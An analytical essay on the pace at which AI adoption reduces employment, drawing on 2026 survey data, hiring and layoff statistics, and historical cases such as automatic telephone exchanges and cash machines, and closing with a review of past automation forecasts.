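Legal approval is slow in the fields where errors hurt people. Three federal agencies regulate AI tools in American health care, according to *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024). Approval also doesn't settle who is responsible for a mistake. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, yet hospitals are short of radiologists, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out. The shortage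 is partly due to an ageing population, but also arises because radiologists still sign the reports. Legislators could reduce the delay by letting AI decide some cases alone, and insurers could help by covering its errors.

Large organisations also buy slowly, and often without the means to judge what they are buying. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* warns that a hospital unable to test a product on its own patients has to rely on the seller's promises. Organisations adopt products more readily when the benefit is obvious. For example, AI that takes notes during appointments saves doctors about 20 minutes a day, which they can notice within a week. Many employees also seem to bypass the purchasing department by using their own accounts.

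### Habits and the redesign of work

Even when AI is available and allowed, people in the same job differ widely in whether they use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the workers who do them, and that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

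Age, education and sex explain little of this variation. Experience with AI explains more, since people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suspect that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for some obviously useful purpose and then benefit from in other tasks. If so, people will use AI for more of their work over the coming years even if models don't improve. People with more freedom at work also seem to use AI more. Special education teachers and laundry workers both use it at about double the predicted rate.

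Good product design can reduce how much users have to learn. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically.

Redesigning the work usually takes longest. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days to settle, but staff spend only two hours on it. If AI halves those two hours, the customer still waits almost ten days, because the file spends most of that time waiting for approval. To pay within a day, the insurer has to decide which claims AI may approve, how to catch fraud, and what to do with the people who now approve claims, some of whom will help make these decisions.

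Agents need less redesign, because a worker can hand one a task much as she would to a colleague. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handles at least one task that they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. But an insurer that replaces a claims assistant with an agent still has the same queues. Agents can therefore bring the first savings sooner without speeding up the larger ones. A new insurer could avoid this problem by building its process around AI from the start, and if it took enough customers from older companies, their slowness would matter less.

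### Why adoption figures disagree

Surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of how far AI has spread. The Census Bureau surveys businesses. Gallup polls employees, and Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports the results. Bick and colleagues ask workers each quarter about the previous week, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their recent results. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about profit in *The state of AI in 2026*.

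| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses using AI in any function | 25% |
| Gallup | Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees using AI at work daily | 16% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39% |
| McKinsey | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

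Much of the difference comes from how often people use AI. Gallup's 53% includes someone who asked a chatbot for help in March and again in June. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 30% of people who use AI for work had not used it in the past week. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study involving Gallup, which found that 28% of employees use it at least weekly.

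The share of businesses that use AI is also lower than the share of workers those businesses employ, because most businesses are small and small ones use AI less. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it but 55% of workers are employed by a firm that has. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data from last winter, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

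Firms that report using AI employ only 32% of workers. Yet about 41% of workers reported using AI for their jobs in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The surveys don't cover exactly the same people, but the gap suggests that many employees use AI at firms that report not using it.

In McKinsey's surveys, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on profit, even though the Census Bureau found that only 25% of companies use AI. Both figures can be right because McKinsey's surveys include many large companies, while the Census figure covers businesses of all sizes. The 37% also counts effects of any size, so it doesn't measure how much money companies have made from AI.

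Census Bureau figures on AI use from before November 2025 are too low to compare with today's. That month, the Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). On the new question, the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December to early May (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and has since reached 25%.

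Firms have also stopped overestimating how quickly they will adopt AI. In late 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to an article in TechInformed. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, which is probably the best sign in the business data that adoption is speeding up.

### How many hours AI saves

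Adoption figures say little about the amount of work involved. For that, three numbers have to be multiplied together:

hours saved in the economy = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent with it × time saved per hour spent with it

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week. Workers as a whole spent 6.3% of their hours with it and saved 2.2%. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they spent 6.3 / 39.2, or about 16%, of their time with AI. They saved 2.2 / 6.3, or about 35%, of an hour for each hour they used it. The equation is then

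39.2% × 16% × 35% = 2.2%

A user with a 40-hour week therefore spends about six and a half hours with AI and saves two and a quarter hours. Savings were similar in the Census Bureau's household survey, where 56% of people who had used AI in the past week saved two hours or less. The average saving across all workers is 53 minutes a week.

Changing one number at a time shows where larger savings could come from. The last row is a hypothetical case in which people spend a day a week directing agents and get back work that would have taken them six days.

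| | Share of workers | Share of their hours | Saved per hour with AI | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 39% | 16% | 35% | 2.2% |
| Everyone uses AI as today's users do | 100% | 16% | 35% | 5.6% |
| Today's users spend half their time with it | 39% | 50% | 35% | 6.9% |
| A few people direct agents | 2% | 20% | 500% | 2.0% |

The people in the last row each do the work of two, but if they make up only 2% of workers, the economy gains only as much as it would from 2% more workers. Reports of programmers doubling their output are therefore compatible with economic statistics that barely change. Total output would rise quickly if workers in accounts departments and call centres also doubled theirs.

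These are people's own estimates, and they may forget the time they spent fixing AI's mistakes. They may also spend the saved time on breaks instead of more work. On the other hand, if the people saving time earn one and a half times the average wage, 2.2% of hours is worth 3.3% of the national wage bill.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson coined the term "productivity J-curve" for a pattern in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Productivity dips because firms invest staff time in reorganising before that work produces anything to sell.

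Suppose the insurer has 100 people who settle 1,000 claims a week. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the process, so the firm settles 900 claims a week with the same payroll, and productivity falls by 10%. When the new process is ready, the ten return to settling claims, and all 100 people together settle 1,300 a week, 30% more than at the start.

Part of the dip is an accounting error. Official statistics count the ten people's hours as work but mostly don't count the new process as a product, so those people seem to have made nothing. Later, the statistics count the additional claims but leave out the earlier investment that made them possible. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and grows too fast afterwards.

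*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found that AI at first lowered productivity and profits in American factories, especially in older businesses, but that early adopters later grew faster. The later growth was measured only in factories that survived, so it overstates the gains for adopters as a whole. The study also covers industrial AI, which is harder to install than a chatbot, from before ChatGPT.

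The J-curve offers a reason why companies that use AI may not have profited from it yet. But it can also be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, since a firm at the bottom of the curve looks just like one that has wasted its money. We can only tell them apart later, by seeing whether the firms that reorganised first outperform the others.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known argument that AI will change the economy gradually. It divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the first three stages with language models, AI code editors and people who use AI to build simple apps. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so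 faster research does little to help organisations and laws adapt sooner.

"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to keep improving and compares it to electricity, which also took decades to transform industry. The paper's companion newsletter, which has the same name, says that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to the paper's view.

The evidence here is mostly about how people use AI once they have it. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

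They also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. In law, both sides may use the gains to compete by producing more documents, without anyone getting justice sooner. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, concludes that Amodei's warnings of rapid job losses are unlikely to come true.

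The argument explains well why hours saved have grown slowly. It is less useful for predicting when the slow period will end, and Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to offer dated scenarios. Their most specific figures are from 2025 or earlier, before agents were common. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### The case that AI is spreading faster

Generative AI has spread faster than any earlier technology with comparable data, including the personal computer and the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review. About 40% of US adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that many of the 40% hardly used AI. Both points are fair, but AI's low price is a reason for it to spread quickly, so it hardly counts against the claim.

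The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor should look at individual workers rather than institutions. A doctor can open ChatGPT between patients, while a hospital took months of meetings to buy a sepsis alarm. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The 76% is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's 12%, but the gap probably reflects differences in the questions and respondents more than differences in medical practice.

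The group also argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cares mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies don't need anyone's permission to use their own models. This is a good argument about the speed of AI research, but a weaker one about accountants' jobs, which depend on what thousands of ordinary firms do.

The two sides disagree most about whether better AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, while the AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to help people get around them, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The answer probably differs between the steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, costs less to set up and works with old software more easily, but it can't sign an audit or vote in a legislature. So AI should spread fastest in work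 such as freelance writing and programming, where one person can decide to use it, and slowest where a regulator must approve it first.

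## How AI use turns into fewer jobs: hiring, departures and recessions

At the average rate for mid-2026, AI saves 50 employees, in total, about as much time as one of them works. Their employer could manage with 49 people, but no single employee has become unnecessary, because each saves less than an hour a week. The easiest way to use the saving to reduce the payroll is to wait until somebody leaves and divide their work among the rest.

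An employer that waits for someone to leave instead of dismissing a worker usually doesn't wait long. If 12% of a staff of 50 leave each year, six people will go, or about one every two months. Paying an extra worker for two months on an $80,000 salary costs about $13,000. Dismissing someone today might cost $20,000 in severance, and the people who remain may start looking for other jobs.

The employer also can't be sure that AI will do the work well enough. If it doesn't, a firm that left a job vacant can advertise it, but a firm that dismissed an experienced employee has to recruit after paying severance and losing what she knew about its clients.

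Managers may also have personal reasons for keeping people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes eight listed by the political writer Richard Hanania, including having people to boss around and not feeling like "a bad guy for cutting jobs". A manager can avoid that guilt by leaving a vacancy open, but one who likes having subordinates will want to fill it, so some of the time AI saves may never lead to fewer jobs.

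Firms can rely on waiting for people to leave only while the savings from AI are small. If AI let the firm manage with 30 people instead of 50, a complete hiring freeze would take four years to reach that number, and few firms would pay so many surplus staff for that long. Layoffs should therefore become common once AI reduces the number of people a firm needs faster than people leave. An average saving of 2.2% of working hours is well below that point.

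### Shrinking without layoffs

The same arithmetic applies to a whole occupation. If d is the share of workers who leave it each year and p is the share of leavers whom employers replace, then

employment next year = employment now × [1 − d × (1 − p)]

With d at 12% and p at one half, an occupation of 1,000 people shrinks by 6% in the first year, to 940, without any layoffs. The table shows what happens if employers replace more or fewer of the people who leave.

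| Share of leavers replaced | Hired in the first year | Employed after one year | Employed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three-quarters | 90 | 970 | 859 |
| Half | 60 | 940 | 734 |
| None | 0 | 880 | 528 |

When employers replace only half of the workers who leave, hiring drops by 50% at once while employment drops by 6%. Hiring figures should therefore show an effect of AI well before employment figures do. Those who lose out are mostly people trying to enter the occupation. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found employers in exposed occupations have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

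In this formula, leaving means leaving the occupation, by retiring or changing careers. A lawyer who moves to another firm creates one vacancy and fills another, so the number of lawyers stays the same. A single firm also loses people to other firms, so it can shrink faster than the occupation as a whole.

People also leave their jobs less often when new ones are hard to find. Azar and colleagues found that direct moves to another employer had fallen by 29% in the most exposed jobs. If a firm's departures fell by the same proportion, from 12% a year to 8.5%, replacing half the leavers would shrink its workforce by only about 4% a year. An employer that had counted on people leaving would have to accept slower savings or start dismissing staff.

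### Hiring and layoffs in autumn 2026

US employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4% of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1%, according to Lichtenberg. Both rates were the same in October, when 2.1% of workers quit (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). That is about 3.3 million people, twice as many as were laid off. If employers had left one in 30 of those workers' jobs empty, they would have cut about 110,000 jobs in a month without laying off anyone else.

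New claims for unemployment benefits are also very low. They fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the fewest since May 1969, when the workforce was about half as large. In ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, warns that figures from around Thanksgiving are hard to trust. But the four-week average was only 194,000. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs had already described an average of 195,000 earlier in November as the lowest in the history of the series.

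These figures rule out a large wave of layoffs, but jobs could still be disappearing as people leave and aren't replaced. The figures would miss those losses because a retiring accountant doesn't claim unemployment benefits, and a graduate who isn't hired to replace her usually doesn't either.

Low hiring doesn't prove AI's influence either. High interest rates and unpredictable trade policy discouraged hiring in 2025, according to ABC News, and employers added an average of just 9,700 jobs a month that year. Job growth has been faster in 2026, even though AI is much better.

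Some of the October figures are evidence against an AI effect. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that Irwin notes include some of the jobs most vulnerable to AI. But vacancies don't always lead to hires, and the overall hiring rate didn't change.

The November jobs report was worse, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the government also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. With revisions that large, a fall of 6,000 in one month is weak evidence of an effect of AI.

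### Why automation costs more jobs in recessions

Routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators, have become a smaller part of US employment over the past four decades. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the job losses in these occupations happened during economic downturns. They also show that the failure of routine jobs to recover can account for why employment recovered more slowly than output after recent recessions.

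*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar finding that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs published in October. The share of Americans in routine jobs was stable while the economy was growing, but it fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. The list leaves out the milder recession of 1990–91.

Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years. On that basis, an occupation of 100,000 people would lose about 12,000 more jobs if unemployment rose from 4% to 7% than if it stayed at 4%. Some of this may be the ordinary effect of a recession, since a one-point rise in unemployment means roughly 1% fewer people in work even without technological disruption.

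The effect on unemployment was much smaller. When new technology raised an industry's productivity, the resulting rise in unemployment was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points larger if national unemployment was already rising. Both results can be true if most people who lose their jobs to technology eventually find work in another occupation.

A recession can speed up automation. For example, a company might have 100 clerks and software that could do the work of 15 of them. While orders are strong, managers are too busy to reorganise the office, and nobody wants to deal with dismissals. Then orders fall by a tenth, and the company has to cut about ten jobs anyway. It dismisses clerks whose work the software can do, and doesn't hire them back when orders recover.

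David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, also at Goldman, described this in 2025 as companies using recessions to "restructure and streamline their workforce". Reorganising also disrupts less work in a recession. An insurer that moves ten people from settling claims to redesigning the process gives up less work if there are fewer claims to settle. Fewer people quit when jobs are scarce, so a company that wants to shrink in a recession can't rely on departures and has more reason to lay people off.

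### What this means for measuring the lag

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, helped by a boom in AI investment, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). If automation eliminates jobs mostly in recessions, we can't use the low number of layoffs during such growth to predict how many there will be in the next recession.

For example, suppose AI makes ten of every 100 jobs in an occupation unnecessary, and employers eliminate one of them in each year of growth but six in a year of recession. After two years of growth, two jobs are gone, and an economist who extended the trend would expect the change to take ten years. A recession in the third year would shorten that to five years, and one in the eighth year would shorten it to eight. The lag then depends partly on the date of the next recession, which forecasters are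 bad at predicting and which may have nothing to do with AI.

This argument relies on only four or five recessions, all different. In 2020, governments closed businesses to slow a pandemic. Around 2001, competition from Chinese imports was also eliminating factory jobs. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which shrinks in most recessions whether or not machines are improving. The failure of these jobs to return is therefore better evidence of automation than their initial loss. Studying 25 occupations adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all went through the same few recessions.

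If the next recession began with a collapse in AI investment, companies might have less money for new AI projects just when they most wanted to save on staff. But a glut of computing power would make AI cheaper to use.

Goldman itself doesn't think a recession is necessary for AI to displace more workers. Its outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg summarises, includes no recession. Goldman expects one more year of little hiring and few layoffs before displacement increases, and Briggs estimated in October that it could reach 9% of workers.

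People who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 needed about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one, according to research by Mei that Lichtenberg describes. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. They were looking for work while layoffs were rare, and people who lose similar jobs in a recession will probably have more trouble finding it.

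### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the 1.6 million people employers lay off each month.

This count includes a job only if a company announces the layoff and names AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes, withdrawn job adverts and teams that shrink as people leave, even though these are the cheapest ways for a company to benefit from AI.

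Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs, keeps a similar tally. It has listed AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Its total had reached 214,218 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total before November was about 193,000, and Goldman's figure for roughly the same period is 8% higher.

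Both counts miss most layoffs, whatever their cause. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). At September's layoff rate, they would have laid off more than 17 million people in that time, so the announcements cover about 4% of layoffs. Employers blamed AI for 21% of the announced cuts. If that share applied to all layoffs, AI would account for more than 300,000 layoffs a month, which is hard to believe when the layoff rate is near its historic low. Companies that announce job cuts are probably larger than average and quicker to adopt AI.

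The monthly figures also vary far more than AI's abilities do. The May figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and the June figures come from a later 2026 edition.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large companies can account for most of a month's total, so the timing of their announcements matters a lot. Companies may also change their minds about what is wise to say. These factors could explain the change between May and October, since AI didn't get worse in that time.

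Some companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who says that AI has made 1,000 jobs unnecessary sounds more competent than one who admits to weak sales or hiring too many people. Other companies have reasons to play it down, since staff and customers may resent software replacing people. A company may also not know the cause. If it loses a contract and introduces AI in the same quarter, its managers may be unable to tell how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

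A company can also lay people off because of AI without using AI to do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for some roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, as Lichtenberg reports. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for a data centre could truthfully cite AI as the reason, but this isn't displacement, because no technology has taken over their work.

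Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes. This would also help outsiders, who could check a year later whether AI is doing that work.

Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods maker, comes closer to passing this test than most. In November it said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The plan probably accounts for much of that month's rise in cuts blamed on AI. Andy Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more announced cuts than any other state.

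But a company may carry out an announced cut without laying anyone off. If 12% of Procter & Gamble's product-supply staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, the staff will shrink by 22% in four years, which would meet the company's target.

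## How long earlier technologies took to change jobs, and how earlier forecasts fared

We don't yet know how long AI will take to change jobs, because the change is still under way. Some earlier changes are complete, and one of the best documented is the switch to automatic telephone exchanges. Almon Strowger invented the automatic exchange in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, replaced the last of its local operators 89 years later, in 1978.

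### Telephone operators

Before automatic exchanges, operators connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used AT&T's archives to find out why the company kept its operators for so long.

AT&T tested automatic telephone equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. By 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, so AT&T advised its regional companies to install them in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

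AT&T also had to change a business it had built around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. The company needed another way to do each task. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and regulators had to approve new prices. In cities with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, so AT&T had to match letters to the numbers on the dial before they could dial the name.

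The size of towns explains much of the delay after 1919. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of telephones, from about 125,000 in a town with 500 telephones to more than a billion in a city with 45,000. Automatic exchanges saved the most money in large cities, where the number of possible connections overwhelmed the operators. Small towns had little to gain until they grew or the equipment improved.

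Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured how the switch to dial affected jobs in 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. As soon as a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Nationally, the growth of the telephone business kept creating operator jobs until about 1950, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020). The local losses therefore didn't show in the national total for 30 years after Norfolk switched.

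Ten years after their city switched, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women before it, because employers were hiring more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff. This recovery seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

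### Electricity, cash machines, computers and film

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about 20 more years to reach half, according to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David.

Factories of the time had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often required a new building.

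Productivity growth in manufacturing sped up in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the increase to the spread of these motors. His paper is about productivity, so it gives only a rough date for the effect on jobs. US factories employed about as many people in 1929 as in 1919, although they produced far more.

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. For every 20 urban tellers in 1988, there were therefore 18.6 in 2004 (13 × 1.43), a fall of only 7%.

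This case now looks like weaker evidence that automation needn't reduce employment, though people often cite it for that. Cash machines may not explain all the new branches, because a 1994 law also made it easier for banks to open branches in other states. The number of tellers has also fallen since, from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in the early 2020s. Cash machines had replaced only one of the reasons people visited a branch, but online and mobile banking removed most of them.

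How long office computers took to eliminate jobs depends on which computer one counts from. SciTechDaily reports that clerical jobs grew from 1940 until about 1980, when automation started to eliminate them. That was about 30 years after the Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers, in 1951. But there was almost no lag if one counts from the first computers that ordinary offices could afford, since IBM released its personal computer in 1981.

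Digital photography affected jobs faster, but in a much smaller occupation. Digital cameras were outselling film cameras in the United States by about 2003. A forecaster whose comments appear on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* writes that the number of people who develop and print photographs halved between 2010 and 2015, but gives no source.

If the figure is right, the occupation shrank by only about 13% a year, even though the technology behind the job was already obsolete. With 12% of workers leaving each year, a complete hiring freeze would have shrunk it almost as fast.

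| Technology | When it worked | When jobs changed | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | 1882 (central power station) | 1920s | Owners had to redesign their factories |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | 1889 (invention); 1917 (good enough for large cities) | From 1919 in cities that switched; after about 1950 nationally | Operators' work affected the whole business, and small towns gained little |
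| Cash machines | About 1970 | About 2010 | Banks opened more branches, and customers still visited them |
| Office computers | 1951 (early commercial machine); 1981 (IBM's personal computer) | About 1980 | Early machines were expensive, and office work was growing |
| Digital photography | About 2003 (outsold film cameras) | Halved between 2010 and 2015 | People gave up film and prints gradually |

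### What the old lags imply for AI

The lags in the table range from almost nothing to about 60 years and depend heavily on the starting date, so there is no typical lag to apply to AI. For AI, the starting date could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the arrival of agents that can finish a day's work, or a future date when AI becomes reliable enough for a particular job.

In most of these cases, growing demand hid the effect on jobs for years. Americans made more calls, visited more bank branches and produced more paperwork, so total employment held up while machines took over part of the work. Employment fell when demand stopped growing fast enough, or when a better technology removed the need for the service. Steady employment in an occupation that uses AI heavily could therefore mean either that AI isn't replacing anyone or that demand is, for now, growing as fast as productivity.

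A long lag helps the people affected. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and found that working in a declining occupation cost them at most about 2% to 5% of their earnings on average. When an occupation declines gradually, many people can retire or change jobs before their own job disappears, a chance that telephone operators in a city about to switch to dial didn't have.

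AI could spread faster than the technologies in the table because users need less new equipment. AT&T had to give every customer a new telephone, while an office worker can use AI on the computer she already has. AI also improves every few months without the user having to install anything, whereas a cash machine can't gain the ability to approve mortgages, and these improvements in AI may remove some of the obstacles.

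Some older technologies spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which farmers and doctors could adopt without reorganising their work. They cite a distinction by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues between AI that fits into an existing process, such as fraud detection for card payments, and AI that is useful only once a firm has redesigned the process. How long AI takes to have an effect will therefore probably vary a great deal between uses. Historians also tend to study technologies that spread slowly, because the delay needs explaining, so a list like the one in the table probably exaggerates how long adoption usually takes.

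Unlike most firms now deciding whether to use AI, AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged it to invest in machines. But it had little to fear from a rival that automated first. An accounting firm has many rivals, and if one of them uses AI to halve its fees, the others can't take 60 years to respond.

The operators' case is also a weak guide to how easily other work will replace jobs lost to AI. Telephone operation made up about 2% of young women's employment, and dial telephones didn't automate other office work such as typing. If AI can also do much of the work in the occupations that displaced people would normally move to, they will have more trouble finding work than the women who became typists in the 1930s did.

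### Wrong about machines, or wrong about jobs

A forecast that technology will destroy jobs can be wrong because the technology arrives later than predicted, or because employers still need people after it arrives. Both have happened, and they have different implications for AI.

In 1965 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. He was right, however, not to expect mass unemployment, and in 1966 he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems.

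Forecasts about machines often get the timing wrong. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years (Atalay, 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). At congressional hearings around 1940, someone warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took 38. That forecast was right about the outcome and the cause, but it would have been little help to a young operator deciding whether to stay in the job.

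In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the most famous estimate in this debate, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could do all its main tasks. A statistical model then used those judgements to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

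Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", a caveat quoted by lukasseel in *The Work Ahead*. Many readers still took their 47% figure to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. They were also vague about timing, saying these jobs could be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". The fact that 47% of jobs haven't vanished is therefore not evidence against their estimate.

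Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and it was poor for expert work. They thought jobs requiring creativity or social skill would be the hardest to automate, and that low-paid jobs were the most at risk. They gave accountants a 94% probability of computerisation and application developers 4%, but programming has since become one of the things AI does best. The scores were a little better at predicting employment. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew more weakly in occupations with a high or moderate probability of computerisation than in those with a low one, although pay rose in all three groups.

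Other lists of vulnerable jobs have predicted job losses no better. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, cite a well-known study that estimated firms could move about a quarter of US jobs abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined employment since 1999 in occupations considered at risk from automation and found little evidence of a general acceleration in job losses.

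### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Most accounts leave out the ten years, but Chicago Booth Review quotes him in full.

Hinton was much closer to right about the technology than he usually gets credit for. Hospitals now commonly use software to flag urgent scans, look for tumours and measure organs, and in Agarwal's experiment the AI was at least as accurate as most of the radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images.

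His forecast about jobs failed for reasons that had little to do with AI's accuracy. He treated reading scans as the whole job and said that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". An ageing population has since needed more scans, and the American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

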